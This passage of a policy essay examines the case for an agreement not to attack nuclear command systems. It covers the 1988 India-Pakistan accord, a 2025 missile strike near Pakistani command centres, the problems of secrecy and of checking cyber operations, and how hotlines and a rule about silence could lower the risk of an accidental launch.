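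India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of sites every January. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, but not command centres. In May 2025 an Indian missile with AI-based guidance hit the Nur Khan air base, which Su and colleagues place near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said officials had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

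Kimball cites India's strike on a Pakistani air base as an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure. The base's location supports his concern, but it does not show that India meant to disable Pakistan's nuclear command. An agreement that protected only listed command posts might not have prevented a strike on an air base. Wider protected zones would have covered the base, but each side could then hide ordinary military headquarters inside them.

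Secrecy is another difficulty, because a government that lists its command posts gives an attacker a list of targets. It could name only those that are already public, or agree on categories such as warning satellites. Military planners would also have to give up targets that could help them win a conventional war. During the Cold War, the United States planned to strike the Soviet command system. Planners who still think such threats are useful for deterrence may resist a ban that would continue after nuclear weapons had been used.

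Cyberattacks would be the hardest to cover. A state can see that a headquarters has been bombed, but it may never find an intruder in its network. Even if it does, code used to spy on a command system can look like preparation for shutting it down. In the war games described earlier, more than four-fifths of the teams that had a powerful exploit against their neighbour's nuclear command used it in the second scenario. Those teams had made no promise to abstain, but the result suggests that the temptation could be strong.

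An agreement could also make a violation more alarming. In the earlier example of a command post that loses contact, a decapitation strike was the cause only about 9% of the time. If an agreement cut the daily chance of a conventional cause from 10% to 1%, the same as the chance of decapitation, contact would fail on about 2% of days instead of 11%. But the chance that any given failure meant decapitation would rise to about 50%, so officers who lost contact would have more reason to believe they were under such an attack.

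For that reason, a promise not to attack command systems would work best with a hotline and a rule against treating silence as proof of an attack. The promise could be worth making even if a state could not check its rival's cyber operations. Keeping its own missiles and hackers away from the rival's nuclear command makes the state less likely to provoke a launch by accident, whether or not the rival does the same. The case is weaker if the rival's silence would let it prepare a surprise attack, so each government would still need command posts and links that could survive an attack if the promise were broken.
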